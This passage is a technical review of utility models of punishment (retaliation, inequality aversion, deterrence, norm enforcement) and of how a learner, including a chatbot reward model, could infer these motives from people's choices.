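U_i = x_i + Σ [(a_i + λ·a_j)/(1 + λ)]·x_j, with the sum running over the other players.

Each person has a type, a, from −1 (extreme spite) to 1 (extreme altruism), and λ (lambda) is how much others' types matter to her. Theft lowers her estimate of the thief's type, which lowers the weight she puts on his money and can make it negative. At 1:3, where she pays 1 to take 3 from him, she punishes if that weight is below −1/3. Someone whose own type is 0 and whose λ is 1 will pay if she thinks the thief's type is below −2/3. The weight doesn't depend on whom he robbed, so the model can explain why onlookers punish. It can't explain punishment at 1:1, which would need a weight below −1.

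Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, use a simple weighted average:

U_i = (1 − w)·x_i + w·x_j

The weight w takes one value when she is ahead and another when she is behind, and it falls by θ (theta) if the other player has misbehaved. At 1:3, she punishes if w is below −½. Suppose w is normally 0.2 when she is ahead and 0 when she is behind. She punishes in Games A and B if θ is above 0.7, and in Game E if θ is above 0.5. Someone with a θ of 0.6 will therefore punish only in Game E, where the thief got ahead of her.

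θ is the easiest of all these parameters to estimate. The learner only needs a record of who misbehaved, not of what each player thought the other expected. It can then fit θ by ordinary logistic regression, because utility rises or falls in proportion to it. Someone does have to decide what counts as misconduct, which is easy for theft but harder for an offer of 30 out of 100.

The weighted average cannot predict punishment in Game D, however large θ is. At 1:1 both players lose the same amount, so the average falls by exactly the fee whatever the weights are. Subtracting θ times the target's payoff, without changing the weight on the punisher's own money, fixes this. The result is the retaliation term again, with θ in place of ρ·I·h.

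The table shows which choices each model can explain for at least some values of its parameters.

| Model | What makes an act unkind | Games A and B | Game D (1:1) | Game F (a stranger) | Beliefs about beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabin | Gives less than the midpoint of what he could have given | Yes | Yes, as readily as at 1:3 | No | Yes |
| Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger | The same, but in money | Yes | Yes, less readily | No | Yes |
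| Falk and Fischbacher | Leaves her with less than him | No | No | No | Yes |
| Levine | Reveals that he cares little about others | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Charness and Rabin | Counts as misconduct | Yes | No | If harming strangers counts | No |

### Punishment that the target never finds out about

Someone who punishes to deter expects to prevent harm later. The term for this is

δ·k·p

where p is the future harm that the punisher expects to prevent, k is the probability that the target learns of the punishment, and δ (delta) is how much she cares. If k is zero, the whole term is zero, because nobody learns a lesson from a punishment he doesn't know about. Experimenters can therefore switch off deterrence by hiding the punishment.

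Crockett and colleagues compared open and hidden punishment in a trust game. The punishers were 111 men in Zurich, who each played 54 games, each with different people. The trustee could return none, a quarter or half of the money, and the punisher could then spend up to 5 Swiss francs, with each 0.10 removing 0.20 from the trustee. If the punishment was open, the trustee received a letter about it. If it was hidden, he wasn't told, and he couldn't work it out from his payment because he didn't know how much the other players had sent him.

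Punishers spent more on punishing trustees who returned nothing, even when the punishment was hidden and so couldn't deter anyone. They also punished deliberate unfairness more than the same outcome from a computer. Crockett and colleagues conclude that people will pay for retribution alone. But people punished more often and more heavily when the trustee would find out, and among victims this difference was largest when the trustee had returned nothing.

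Revenge, as well as deterrence, may contribute to the difference between open and hidden punishment. Crockett and colleagues point out that punishers may enjoy imagining the trustee reading the letter and feeling bad.

People's stated motives only partly predicted how they punished. On a five-point scale, they rated deterrence 3.06 on average and retribution 1.75. Those who rated deterrence higher more strongly preferred open punishment (a correlation of 0.42), but ratings for retribution were unrelated to how much people spent on it. A learner that asked people why they punish would underestimate ρ.

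People don't seem to need to see the results of their punishment to punish. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* analyses 203 people in a single public goods game. Some knew they would later learn whether the other players regretted their contributions and what those players would contribute next time, but this didn't significantly change how much they punished. The target found out about the punishment in both conditions, so people could have been punishing to deter in either one. The result is therefore evidence only against a separate term for the punisher's curiosity about the results.

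### Wanting the offender to know why

A punisher may also want the offender to understand why he was punished, even if he'll never have another chance to offend. The simplest way to model this is to add a fixed amount, μ (mu), when the offender learns why he lost money.

Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020), in *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*, made people choose between delivering a reason and doing more damage. Two players had to complete 50 small tasks for equal pay, and one of them assigned at least 40 to the other. The other player could then leave the first one's surprise bonus of $1 alone, cut it by 50 cents, or cut it by 90 cents. Punishing was free. Only the 50-cent cut came with a message, which differed between groups:

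| What the target learned from the 50-cent cut | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| That someone had cut the bonus | 26% |
| That the cut was for being unfair | 41% |
| That it was for being unfair, and that the partner had decided on it | 34% |

Letting people give a reason reduced the share who chose the harsher punishment from 43% to about 25%, but hardly changed the share who didn't punish at all. Those who switched evidently preferred explaining the cut to destroying another 40 cents. Revealing the punisher's identity to the target didn't make the message more attractive, so the model doesn't need a separate term for it.

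Molnar and colleagues considered whether deterrence could explain the result. People who thought the milder cut would make their partner treat others better were more likely to choose it, but controlling for this belief reduced the effect of the explanation by only 17%. The true figure may be higher, because they measured the belief with a single question after the choice, and a rough measure of a motive usually accounts for less of an effect than the motive itself does.

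They also report very little pure retribution, which seems to contradict Crockett and colleagues, but much of the disagreement comes from using the word differently. Molnar and colleagues mean a wish to make the offender feel bad, and telling him only about the cut had no significant effect. Crockett and colleagues mean a wish to take money from someone who behaved badly, whether he notices or not. Molnar and colleagues found that 63% of people cut the bonus when the target would never know. They attribute this to a concern for fair outcomes, but they had no condition in which a computer assigned the work, so retaliation could explain the cuts just as well.

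The intention factor, I, has to measure how intentional the harm seemed to the punisher, who may be mistaken. In the experiment, the players who assigned the work couldn't have divided it fairly, because their only options were to give away 40 tasks or 45. The people who punished them didn't know this.

Messages can also replace fines, and people use the two differently. In *Different Carrots and Different Sticks*, Leibbrandt and López-Pérez (2014) let one group pay a small fixed fee to change another player's earnings, and a second group pay the same fee to send a score expressing approval or disapproval. People mostly disapproved of choices that harmed them or departed from an equal split. Fines depended most on whether the other player was richer, and to some extent on harm. A learner that estimated its weights from fines would therefore misjudge what people disapprove of.

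### Punishing on someone else's behalf

The retaliation term is zero for an onlooker. One way to explain why onlookers punish is to let them care about the gap between other people. Tang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Strengths of social ties modulate brain computations for third-party punishment*, use

U = x₃ − p − γ·|x₁ − 3p − x₂|

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the amounts of money the offender, the victim and the onlooker have, p is what the onlooker spends on punishing, and γ (gamma) is how much she minds the gap between the other two. In Game F, punishing cuts that gap from 40 pence to 10, so it is worth the fee to her if γ is above one third.

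Tang and colleagues asked 31 students to imagine that people they knew had divided money unfairly with a stranger. The students punished less when they felt closer to the offender. In the best-fitting version of the formula, each unit of punishment counts for more when the offender is close, so the punisher stops sooner. A learner that ignored closeness would infer that people care less about fairness when their friends are unfair.

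Every unfair division in that study was somebody's choice, so the students may have been responding to a broken rule and not to the gap. Crockett and colleagues separated the two. Some of their punishers lost nothing to the trustee's own decision but saw him return nothing to a bystander. They punished him more than when a computer had made the same decision, even in secret. The gap was the same in both cases, so γ can't explain the difference. The model needs a norm term:

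ν·I·b·d

where b is the harm that the target did to anyone by breaking a rule, and ν (nu) is how much the punisher cares about the rule. A victim has both this motive and her own wish to retaliate, so she should punish more than an onlooker. Crockett and colleagues found exactly that, with the same number of players and the same payoffs in both situations. Being the victim increased people's desire for retribution but not their preference for open punishment.

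### Punishing cooperators and hitting back

None of these terms explains why people punish someone who has behaved well. In *Antisocial punishment across societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same public goods game with 16 groups of participants around the world. In some places people punished only low contributors, while in others they punished high contributors just as much. This antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and weak rule of law.

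Some of these punishers may enjoy getting ahead. The Fehr and Schmidt formula can represent this enjoyment if the learner allows β to be negative, so the model doesn't need a separate term for rank. Crockett and colleagues saw only a few cases of antisocial punishment, but those punishers spent as much in secret as in the open. This suggests they wanted to do damage, not to teach anyone to cooperate less.

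In repeated games, a player may also fine a cooperator because he thinks that the cooperator fined him earlier. The model needs no new term for this, since the fine he received is another harm. Suppose that a thief in Game E could pay 10 pence to fine the victim who punished him 30 pence. He lost 30 pence to her fine, so retaliating is worth 900ρ to him, and he'll do it if his ρ is above 1/90. The victim needed a ρ above 1/60 to punish him. If they have the same preferences, the thief will therefore retaliate more readily than the victim punished, unless he accepts that he deserved the fine. If he thinks that half of it was fair, and the model counts only the other half as harm, his threshold doubles to 1/45.

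In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) found that targets retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments, and that cooperators punished less when retaliation was possible. Expected retaliation raises the cost of punishing. If punishing carries a 10-pence fee and a 20% chance of losing 30 pence to retaliation, its expected cost is 16 pence.

### The combined utility

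With all of these terms, the gain from punishing is

−f − q·c + I·d·(ρ·h + ν·b) + δ·k·p + μ·m + α·s·[ε + (1 − ε)·I] − β·l + γ·g

Here f is the fee, q is the chance that the target retaliates, and c is what the punisher would then lose. The variable m is 1 if the target learns why she punished him and 0 otherwise. Punishing reduces her payoff shortfall by s, increases her payoff lead by l, and narrows the payoff gap between other people by g.

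The table shows what each term is worth in pence after a theft. The last column is for a partner in Game B who did nothing. Nobody can retaliate in these games, so the participant punishes if the terms in her column add up to more than the 10-pence fee.

| Term | A | B | C | D | E | F | Harmless partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | 600ρ | 600ρ | 0 | 200ρ | 600ρ | 0 | 0 |
| Norm | 600ν | 600ν | 0 | 200ν | 600ν | 600ν | 0 |
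| Deterrence | δ·k·p | δ·k·p | 0 | δ·k·p | δ·k·p | δ·k·p, if she wants to protect others | 0 |
| Message | μ | μ | 0 | μ | μ | μ | 0 |
| Being behind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20α | 0 | 0 |
| Being ahead | −20β | −20β | −20β | 0 | 0 | −5β | −20β |
| Gap between others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30γ | 0 |

Rosa has a ρ of 0.06, and her other parameters are zero. Tom, the egalitarian, has an α of 1, an ε of 1 and a γ of 0.5, so punishing gives him 20 pence of utility in Game E and 15 in Game F, and he doesn't punish in the other games. The formula also gives the right result for both of them when the lucky stranger is 20 pence ahead and nobody is to blame. A fine that closes the gap is worth 20 pence to Tom and nothing to Rosa.

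*Pay It Forward* (Chuan and Zhang, 2024) models gifts to strangers with one formula that combines altruism, inequality aversion and a wish to pass on kindness. In the experiment, altruism and the wish to pass on kindness led people to give, while inequality aversion discouraged giving. When motives oppose each other, a learner that leaves one out will misjudge the strength of the others.

### Which terms can a learner leave out?

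A model of sanctions needs terms for the fee, retaliation and the dislike of being behind, because neither retaliation nor the payoff gap alone can explain people's punishments. It needs the intention factor just as much, because without that factor the learner will expect people to take revenge for accidents. A learner that also observes onlookers needs ν or γ, and it can tell which one only if some payoff gaps arise by chance.

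Other terms depend on the setting. Deterrence matters when the target will learn of the punishment and could offend again, and the risk of retaliation matters when he can identify the punisher. Whether a learner should allow a negative β may depend on where the people live. In the steal-and-punish games, no condition varies what the target learns, so δ·k·p and μ would merge into a single constant and there would be no point in estimating them separately.

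Every extra term also makes it easier to mistake noise for a motive. The full formula has eight weights, and each participant in the steal-and-punish games made only twelve decisions. At the 3% slip rate that Claessens and colleagues estimate, about 31% of people will make at least one mistake. Suppose someone who never wants to punish does so once by mistake, in Game F. The full model can fit this choice perfectly with a γ above one third, but it will then predict that she pays to help strangers. A model without γ would correctly treat the choice as a mistake.

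Belief-based models are also difficult because a learner can fit the person's behaviour by changing the expectation it attributes to them, without changing the weights. Either choice in Game B is therefore consistent with the same weight on kindness. Asking people what they expected, as Dhaene and Bouckaert did, limits this freedom, but few records of real sanctions include people's expectations. For most purposes, a learner does better with a simple measure of harm and a judgement about whether the harm was deliberate. It can start with ρ, α and γ, and add another weight only when that improves its predictions of choices it hasn't yet seen.

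## How can a learner tell the motives apart?

A learner can estimate how strongly someone wants to retaliate only if it observes them in situations where retaliation and the other motives would lead to different choices. It also needs a sound way to infer this from their choices.

### Choices that separate the motives

Each weight in the combined utility multiplies something an experimenter can change, such as the damage a fine does or whether the target finds out. If the experimenter sets that quantity to zero, the corresponding motive can't affect the choice, and any punishment that remains must have another cause.

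| Change to the game | What it removes | What may still confuse the learner |
|---|---|---|
| The fine equals the fee | Dislike of being behind or ahead | Revenge also becomes more expensive |
| The thief is still poorer than the victim | Dislike of being behind | A poor thief may seem less blameworthy |
| A computer causes the loss | Retaliation, norm enforcement and deterrence | Victims may blame whoever benefits |
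| The target never learns of the fine | Deterrence and the wish to send a message | Open punishment may also make revenge more satisfying |
| The punisher is an onlooker | Retaliation | The gap between the other two may bother her |
| Punishing is free | The cost of punishing | Weak and strong motives lead to the same choice |

An experimenter can equalise the fee and the fine without weakening the punishment by raising the fee. Suppose the fee in Game E rises from 10 pence to 30 while the thief still loses 30. The thief then stays 20 pence ahead whether or not the victim punishes him, so a victim who pays must want something other than a smaller gap. Fewer people will pay the higher fee, but the learner knows how much it rose and can allow for the increase.

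When punishment is free, a learner can see whether someone wants to punish, but not how much. Measuring how much requires the experimenter to vary the fee. If a victim pays 73% of the time when the fee is 10 pence and 50% of the time when it is 20 pence, the logistic rule implies that punishing is worth 20 pence to her and that her consistency is 0.1 per penny. The learner can then use the fee to measure all the other motives in pence.

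Even a varied set of games can leave two motives tangled. Suppose that Nora punishes only to enforce a rule against theft, with a ν of 0.03. Sam retaliates when he is the victim, with a ρ of 0.03, and also dislikes gaps between other people, with a γ of 0.6. After a theft, punishing is worth 18 pence to both of them in Games A, B, E and F, 6 pence in Game D and nothing in Game C. They therefore punish exactly the same thieves. (They differ slightly when nobody steals in Game F, because fining an innocent player would open a gap that Sam dislikes. But neither of them wants to do this, so the difference shows only in how often they do it by mistake.)

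A version of Game F in which a computer moves the 20 pence would distinguish Sam's motive from Nora's. Fining the lucky player would still be worth 18 pence to Sam, but nothing to Nora, because nobody broke a rule.

Some motives also depend on each other, so the experimenter has to test changes in combination. Suppose a victim doesn't mind being ahead, but being behind adds 20 pence to the value of punishing the other player when that player took the money on purpose, and only 5 pence when a computer moved it. Then ε, the share of the dislike of being behind that remains when nobody is to blame, is 0.25. Measuring ε takes four situations: a deliberate and an accidental loss, each with the victim behind and not behind.

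### Three choices and a posterior

For example, a learner might allow for only two motives, retaliation (ρ) and the dislike of being behind (α). Under its utility function, the gain from punishing a theft is −10 + 600ρ + 20α in Game E and −10 + 600ρ in Game B. When a stranger is 20 pence richer by luck, the gain from punishing them is −10 + 20α, assuming that being behind hurts just as much when it's due to luck. The logistic rule then turns each gain into a probability of punishing, here with a consistency of 0.1 per penny.

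The learner also needs a prior, which is the probability it assigns to each set of weights before it sees any choices. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose each motive is either absent or worth 20 pence, which means an α of 1 or a ρ of 1/30. The learner gives each of the four possible combinations a probability of 25%.

After each choice, the learner multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of that choice under the candidate, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. These new probabilities are called the posterior, and they become the prior for the next choice. The probability of a payment in Game E is 27% if the person has neither motive, 73% if she has one and 95% if she has both. The table shows these updates for someone who behaves like Rosa, the retaliator.

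| What the learner has seen | Neither motive | Inequality aversion only | Retaliation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| She pays in Game E | 10% | 27% | 27% | 35% |
| She also pays in Game B | 5% | 13% | 36% | 46% |
| She also leaves the lucky stranger alone | 8% | 8% | 57% | 27% |

After Game E, the two single motives are equally probable. After Game B, retaliation alone is 2.7 times as probable as inequality aversion alone, and after the meeting with the stranger, 7.4 times. If she had refused to pay in Game B and then fined the stranger, the last row would be reversed, with 57% for inequality aversion alone.

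Four candidates are too few for real use. If the learner saw ten payments in Game E and nothing else, the probability of both motives would rise to 88%, because no other candidate makes punishing worth as much as 40 pence. A stronger desire for revenge would explain the payments equally well, but it isn't among the candidates. With a continuous range of weights, the payments would equally support all combinations with the same value of 600ρ + 20α.

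### Recovering weights that the researcher already knows

A researcher can try the method on simulated people before using it on real ones. She chooses the simulated people's weights, has them play the planned games, and tests whether the learner recovers those weights. If the method can't separate two motives, she finds out before paying any participants.

Stanley and colleagues ran this check for a learner that updates its beliefs about another player's motives after every choice. In 945 simulated pairs, one player watched the other choose 24 times between two divisions of money. By the end, the observers' estimates of the choosers' altruism correlated with the true values at 0.89. The correlation was lower when choosers behaved more randomly, falling from between 0.93 and 0.95 for the most consistent choosers to between 0.80 and 0.84 for the least consistent.

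That simulation used only two weights. When Stanley and colleagues simulated people who each made 60 choices, the average correlation fell from 0.97 for a formula with one parameter to 0.63 for seven and 0.44 for nine. Fitting the eight weights of the combined utility to twelve decisions per person would probably give poor estimates of each person's weights, even if the model is right.

### Random payoffs and 526 formulas

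Stanley and colleagues then applied the method to 73 students, who took turns choosing between two divisions of points and predicting what a partner would choose. Each option gave each player a random payoff from 1 to 5, so the four payoffs could form 5⁴ = 625 possible games.

The random payoffs separate generosity from dislike of inequality. In an ordinary dictator game the total is fixed, so each penny that a richer player gives away raises the other's payoff by a penny and narrows the gap by two. Either motive could explain the gift. But if the chooser gets 2 points either way and the other player gets 3 or 5, a generous chooser will pick 5, while one who dislikes being behind will pick 3.

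To decide which motives the formula needed, Stanley and colleagues switched 17 features on and off, such as altruism or separate weights for being behind and ahead. This produced 526 utility functions, which they compared using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = k·ln(n) + 2·(−log-likelihood)

Here k is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. The first term penalises extra parameters, and the second falls as the formula makes the observed choices more probable. A lower score is better, and researchers usually treat a difference of more than 10 as decisive.

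The winning formula has weights for one's own payoff, the other player's payoff, being behind and being ahead. It also has three exponents, which let large amounts count for more or less than proportionally. Removing altruism raised the score by about 442, and giving both kinds of inequality the same weight raised it by about 233. The Fehr and Schmidt formula ranked 292nd.

Stanley and colleagues also tested the selection procedure on simulated people who followed the winning formula. With enough data from each person, the procedure reliably picked that formula out of the 526. The paper gives both 16 and 76 games as the number needed, but the real participants gave about 120 responses each, enough by either figure.

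### Missing motives and interchangeable weights

Stanley and colleagues warn that when a formula leaves out a motive, that motive's effect is attributed to the motives the formula includes. Suppose someone values each point for the other player at 0.3 of a point for herself and doesn't care about inequality. If a learner fits the Fehr and Schmidt formula to choices in which she is always ahead, a β of about 0.23 predicts all of them, so the learner wrongly concludes that she dislikes inequality. The mistake shows only when she is behind, because the formula then needs an α of about −0.23, which Fehr and Schmidt rule out.

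Adding the missing term doesn't always solve the problem. If all three exponents equal 1, the winning formula amounts to a weighted sum of both payoffs, minus α times the shortfall and β times the lead. Here are two people with different weights:

| | Own payoff | Other's payoff | Being behind (α) | Being ahead (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Second person | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

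The first person cares as much about the other player as about herself and mainly dislikes being behind, while the second doesn't value the other player's payoff at all and mainly dislikes being ahead. Yet they make the same choices in all 625 games. When they get 2 points and the other player gets 5, both have a utility of 1.25. When they get 5 and the other player gets 2, both have a utility of 2.75. In general, a learner can add any amount to the own-payoff weight and β, and subtract the same amount from the other-payoff weight and α, without changing any predictions.

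Stanley and colleagues state that splitting inequality aversion into two terms is enough to identify both, but it isn't enough in this linear version. In their winning formula, the four weights can be distinguished only through the exponents, and two of the three exponents were the parameters that their simulations recovered worst. This makes their finding that people mind being ahead more than being behind less secure. They also compared two linear formulas, one with α = 0.75 and β = 0.25, the other with these values swapped. As the algebra predicts, the formula with the stronger aversion to being ahead fitted better when they assumed high self-interest and low altruism, and the other fitted better when they assumed the opposite.

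A model of sanctions can have the same problem if it includes a term for general spite. Between two players, the fine minus the fee always equals the punisher's shortfall closed by punishing plus the lead it creates. So a person who likes taking money from anyone will look like a person who dislikes being behind and enjoys being ahead.

The dictator game has a more basic limit for studying punishment, because the recipient is passive and gives the chooser nothing to retaliate against. Stanley and colleagues chose it for this reason, to study preferences over outcomes alone. But their participants met the same partners again and swapped roles, so a chooser could retaliate for an earlier round. Stanley and colleagues acknowledge that expecting to meet again probably affected people's choices. A third of choosers appeared to put a negative weight on the other player's payoff, but some of this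 apparent spite may have been revenge, which the formula has no term for.

The estimation procedure doesn't have this limit. Stanley and colleagues point out that it works for any model that assigns probabilities to choices, including a model of reciprocity. A researcher could use the combined utility instead, as long as the games include harm that somebody caused.

### How people infer each other's motives

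People have to solve the same problem when they watch others. Stanley and colleagues asked 83 people to predict the choices of four computer players with fixed preferences, one of which always preferred to lose points. A model that assigned probabilities across a fine grid of weights on self-interest and altruism described people's predictions better than any of more than 15,000 models that sorted players into a few types. Its summed error was 5,811, against about 8,470 for the best model with types, even though there were only four kinds of player. But the models covered only these two motives, so they don't show how people infer a desire for revenge.

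Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2024) studied inferences about punishment in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning*. In each of two experiments, 200 Americans first responded to ultimatum offers for themselves. They then responded on behalf of a "Teacher", and after each decision they saw what the Teacher would have preferred. One Teacher rejected offers that gave her much less than half, and another also rejected offers that gave her much more. Finally, participants responded for themselves again.

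In the first experiment, people who had learned from the second Teacher became more willing to give up an unfair advantage. The rate at which they rejected offers that gave them 90 out of 100 rose by 12 percentage points. It did not rise significantly among those who had learned from the first Teacher.

Zhang and colleagues compared two explanations of how people learned. In a reinforcement-learning model, a participant keeps separate scores for accepting and rejecting each kind of offer, and raises a score when that choice matches the Teacher's. In the preference-inference model, the participant assumes that the Teacher values an accepted offer at

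offer − α·max(50 − offer, 0) − β·max(offer − 50, 0)

and a rejection at zero. If the Teacher rejects 30, then 30 − 20α must be below zero, so α must be above 1.5. A participant whose current estimate is lower moves it part of the way:

new α = old α + η·(1.5 − old α)

where η (eta) is the learning rate. With an old estimate of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.2, the new estimate is 0.46. The participant doesn't yet expect the Teacher to reject 30, but now expects her to reject 10, which would have seemed acceptable to her before. She has learned something about an offer on which she received no feedback.

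The preference-inference model described people's choices best. The second experiment tested its prediction directly by withholding feedback on the most extreme offers. People with the second Teacher still became more likely to reject offers of 90 on her behalf. The evidence that this carried over to their own choices was weaker, because the 6-point rise there just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

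The comparison was somewhat unfair to copying, because the reinforcement-learning models stored each kind of offer separately and so couldn't generalise. A copier who treated similar offers alike might have done better. The winning model also has only the two inequality terms. A Teacher who turns down 90 out of 100 isn't avenging a loss, and she would need a β above 1 on Fehr and Schmidt's scale, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible. Participants may have inferred that she was enforcing a rule of equal shares. They seem to have learned something more general than a list of responses, but the experiments don't show which motive they attributed to her.

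### Asking about a round that went differently

When observed choices fit several explanations, a learner can ask for another choice. Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, tested this with simulated proposers in the ultimatum game, who divided 1,000 units. Each proposer demanded

w × (the demand that suits its values) + (1 − w) × (the demand that seems normal)

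The first demand depends on how much the proposer values wealth over fairness. The second is halfway between the lowest demand the proposer has seen rejected and the highest it has seen accepted. The learner knew this formula and had to find w and the preference for wealth.

Suppose that a demand of 600 seems normal and a proposer asks for 650. It may want 700 and give its own values and the norm equal weight, or it may want 800 and give its own values only a quarter of the weight. If the normal demand then falls to 500, the first kind of proposer will ask for 600 and the second for 575. The learner can therefore tell them apart only if the norm changes.

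In the simulations it often changed too little. After ten rounds, a single combination of values fitted best in only 57.4% of cases. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, the learner acted as the responder and accepted or rejected demands so as to widen the range of experience. This raised the figure to 86.7% but took 8.2 extra rounds on average. In the other, the learner asked what the proposer would demand next if an earlier response had been different. This raised the figure to 83.5% with only 1.8 questions on average.

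The conditions were favourable because the simulated proposers followed the known formula without mistakes and answered hypothetical questions perfectly. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that people may find such questions demanding. They also estimated the motives of proposers, not of the responders who punish. Still, a learner could use the same approach for sanctions by asking a victim whether she would have paid if a computer had taken her money. Her answer would be more informative than another payment in Game E, although she might misjudge what she would do.

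### An average that describes nobody

So far the learner has estimated one person's motives at a time. Developers often have too little data for that, so they pool everyone's choices and fit a single reward model, which may not describe anyone if people differ a great deal.

If half the people in a group punish 97% of the time and the other half 3% of the time, the pooled rate is 50%. The pooled model therefore describes a person who is indifferent between punishing and doing nothing, although the group contains no such person. It also overestimates the effect of a lower fee. With a consistency of 0.1 per penny, it predicts that cutting the fee from 10 pence to 5 will raise punishment from 50% to 62%. If the learner models the two halves separately, the predicted rate is about 52%, because the cut has little effect on people who almost always or almost never punish. Real groups can be nearly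 as divided, since many participants in the steal-and-punish games never punished.

A mixture model assumes several types of people and estimates the weights of each type and how common it is. The latent-strategy model of Claessens and colleagues is an example with fixed strategies. Mixtures suit a population with a large block of people who never punish. But they handle gradual differences poorly, and someone with two moderate motives may be assigned to a type that has only one of them.

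A hierarchical model gives each person her own weights but assumes that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, which the learner estimates at the same time. When the learner has little data on someone, it relies more on what it knows about everyone else. Suppose the average α is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one person's choices alone give an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1. If α and the estimation error are both normally distributed, her own data get a weight of 0.5²/(0.5² + 1²) = 0.2, and the combined estimate is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. This keeps the learner from reading too much into a few choices. However, a single normal distribution fits badly when many people have no wish to punish and the rest have a strong one, because it pulls the estimates for both groups towards a middle value that few people have. A learner can combine the two approaches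 by estimating a separate distribution for each type.

People may even need different formulas. When Stanley and colleagues allowed two formulas instead of one, 37 of their 73 participants were better described by the second, which judges payoffs as gains or losses relative to 3 points, the middle of the range. But the overall improvement was small, from 95.4% of the possible gain over chance with one formula to 98.1% with two. Varying the weights was enough to account for most of the differences between people.

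Recent work on artificial agents treats different value systems as different weights on shared components. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give each agent its own weights on a learned list of rewards, one for each value. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends this to groups. People compare two courses of action, saying which they prefer overall and which better serves each value. From these answers, the algorithm learns a shared meaning for each value, sorts people into clusters and estimates a set of weights for each cluster.

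To avoid needless clusters, the learner tries to minimise

(1 − representativeness) / conciseness

Representativeness is the share of a person's comparisons that their cluster predicts correctly, averaged over people. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar clusters disagree. The score is one minus representativeness, divided by conciseness, and lower is better. If two clusters predict 85% of comparisons correctly and disagree on 40%, the score is 0.15/0.40 = 0.375. If adding a third cluster raises representativeness to 90% but lowers conciseness to 20%, the score worsens to 0.10/0.20 = 0.5, so the learner keeps two clusters.

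The separate questions about each value would let a rater say which outcome of a sanction is more equal and which harms the offender more, as well as which she prefers, so the learner would have to guess less about her motives. But the method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much they care about it. People who disagree about whether an act was unfair don't fit this assumption. The weights also have to be positive, so the model can represent someone who barely cares about revenge but not someone who objects to it, unless the designer adds forgiveness as another value.

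### What comparisons of chatbot answers leave out

The comparisons used to train a chatbot's reward model usually show only which answer a rater preferred. Suppose a user asks what to do about a flatmate who took £20. One answer suggests taking something of his in return, and the other suggests talking to him. A rater who prefers the first may sympathise with revenge, expect it to prevent another theft, or find the answer better written.

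More comparisons of this kind wouldn't reveal which motive it was. The rater lost nothing, so her choice isn't evidence of how strongly she would retaliate as a victim. She also gives up nothing by choosing the harsher answer, so her choice shows which answer she prefers but not how much she values the sanction. And if the prompt doesn't say whether the flatmate took the money by mistake, or whether he is poorer than the user, the rater has to guess, and the learner has no record of her guess.

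To learn motives from such comparisons, developers would have to record:

- who suffered the harm, how large it was, and whether the rater was the victim or an onlooker
- whether the harm was deliberate, as far as the rater knew
- what each person has before and after each possible response
- what the rater gives up if she chooses the sanction
- whether the target would learn of the sanction and its reason, and could offend again
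- an anonymous code that links all the choices of the same rater

Developers would also have to vary these details independently. If every deliberate theft in the data leaves the victim poorer than the thief, a learner can't separate retaliation from inequality aversion, even with perfect records. A story has 16 versions if there are two options each for who the victim is, whether the harm was deliberate, who is richer afterwards and whether the target finds out. Adding three different fees makes 48. No rater has to judge all 48, because a hierarchical model can combine answers from many people. To make the fee real, developers could let raters pay for the sanctions they choose out of a small bonus.

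## Can a learner infer the rule behind a sanction?

A learner may know exactly how much someone wants to punish a thief without knowing whether anyone else objects to theft. People who see a sanction often care more about the rule behind it than about how strongly the punisher feels. For example, a tourist who sees a train conductor tell off a passenger for eating wants to know whether the railway forbids eating. But she still has to consider the conductor's motives, because the telling-off is poor evidence of a rule if he simply dislikes the passenger.

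Governments and schools count on people drawing the right conclusion from a punishment. Bregant, Caruso and Shaw (2019) point out that theories of punishment, from deterrence to restorative justice, assume that ordinary people will understand a punishment in a particular way. If they don't, the policy becomes weaker and less legitimate.

### Inferring the wrong and the motive together

Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, set out how an observer could judge the act and the punisher at the same time. The observer imagines an authority who catches someone doing something and chooses a response, p, such as doing nothing, punishing mildly or punishing harshly. The authority weighs three consequences:

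U(p) = α_target·U_target(p) + α₀·α_justice·U_justice(p) + α₁·α_self·U_self(p)

U_target is zero if the authority does nothing and becomes more negative as the punishment gets harsher. Its weight, α_target, measures the authority's bias, from −0.5 for one who wants to hurt the target to 0.5 for one who wants to protect them. U_self is what the authority gains or loses by responding, including any fee, and α_self measures selfishness from 0 to 1. The constants α₀ and α₁ put the terms on a common scale.

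The justice term depends on whether the punishment fits the act. With both slopes written as positive numbers,

harshness(p) = h₀ + η_t·(harm to the target) − η_w·(wrongness of the act)

A response with zero harshness is proportionate, one with negative harshness is too lenient, and one with positive harshness is too harsh. U_justice equals the harshness when it is negative and −γ times the harshness when it is positive, so U_justice is highest when the response is proportionate. Here γ sets how much an excess matters compared with a shortfall, and is unrelated to the earlier γ for gaps between other people. The weight α_justice, from 0 to 1, represents how much the authority cares about proportion.

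The authority chooses by the logistic rule, and the observer applies that rule in reverse:

P(wrongness, motives | p) ∝ P(p | wrongness, motives) × P(wrongness, motives)

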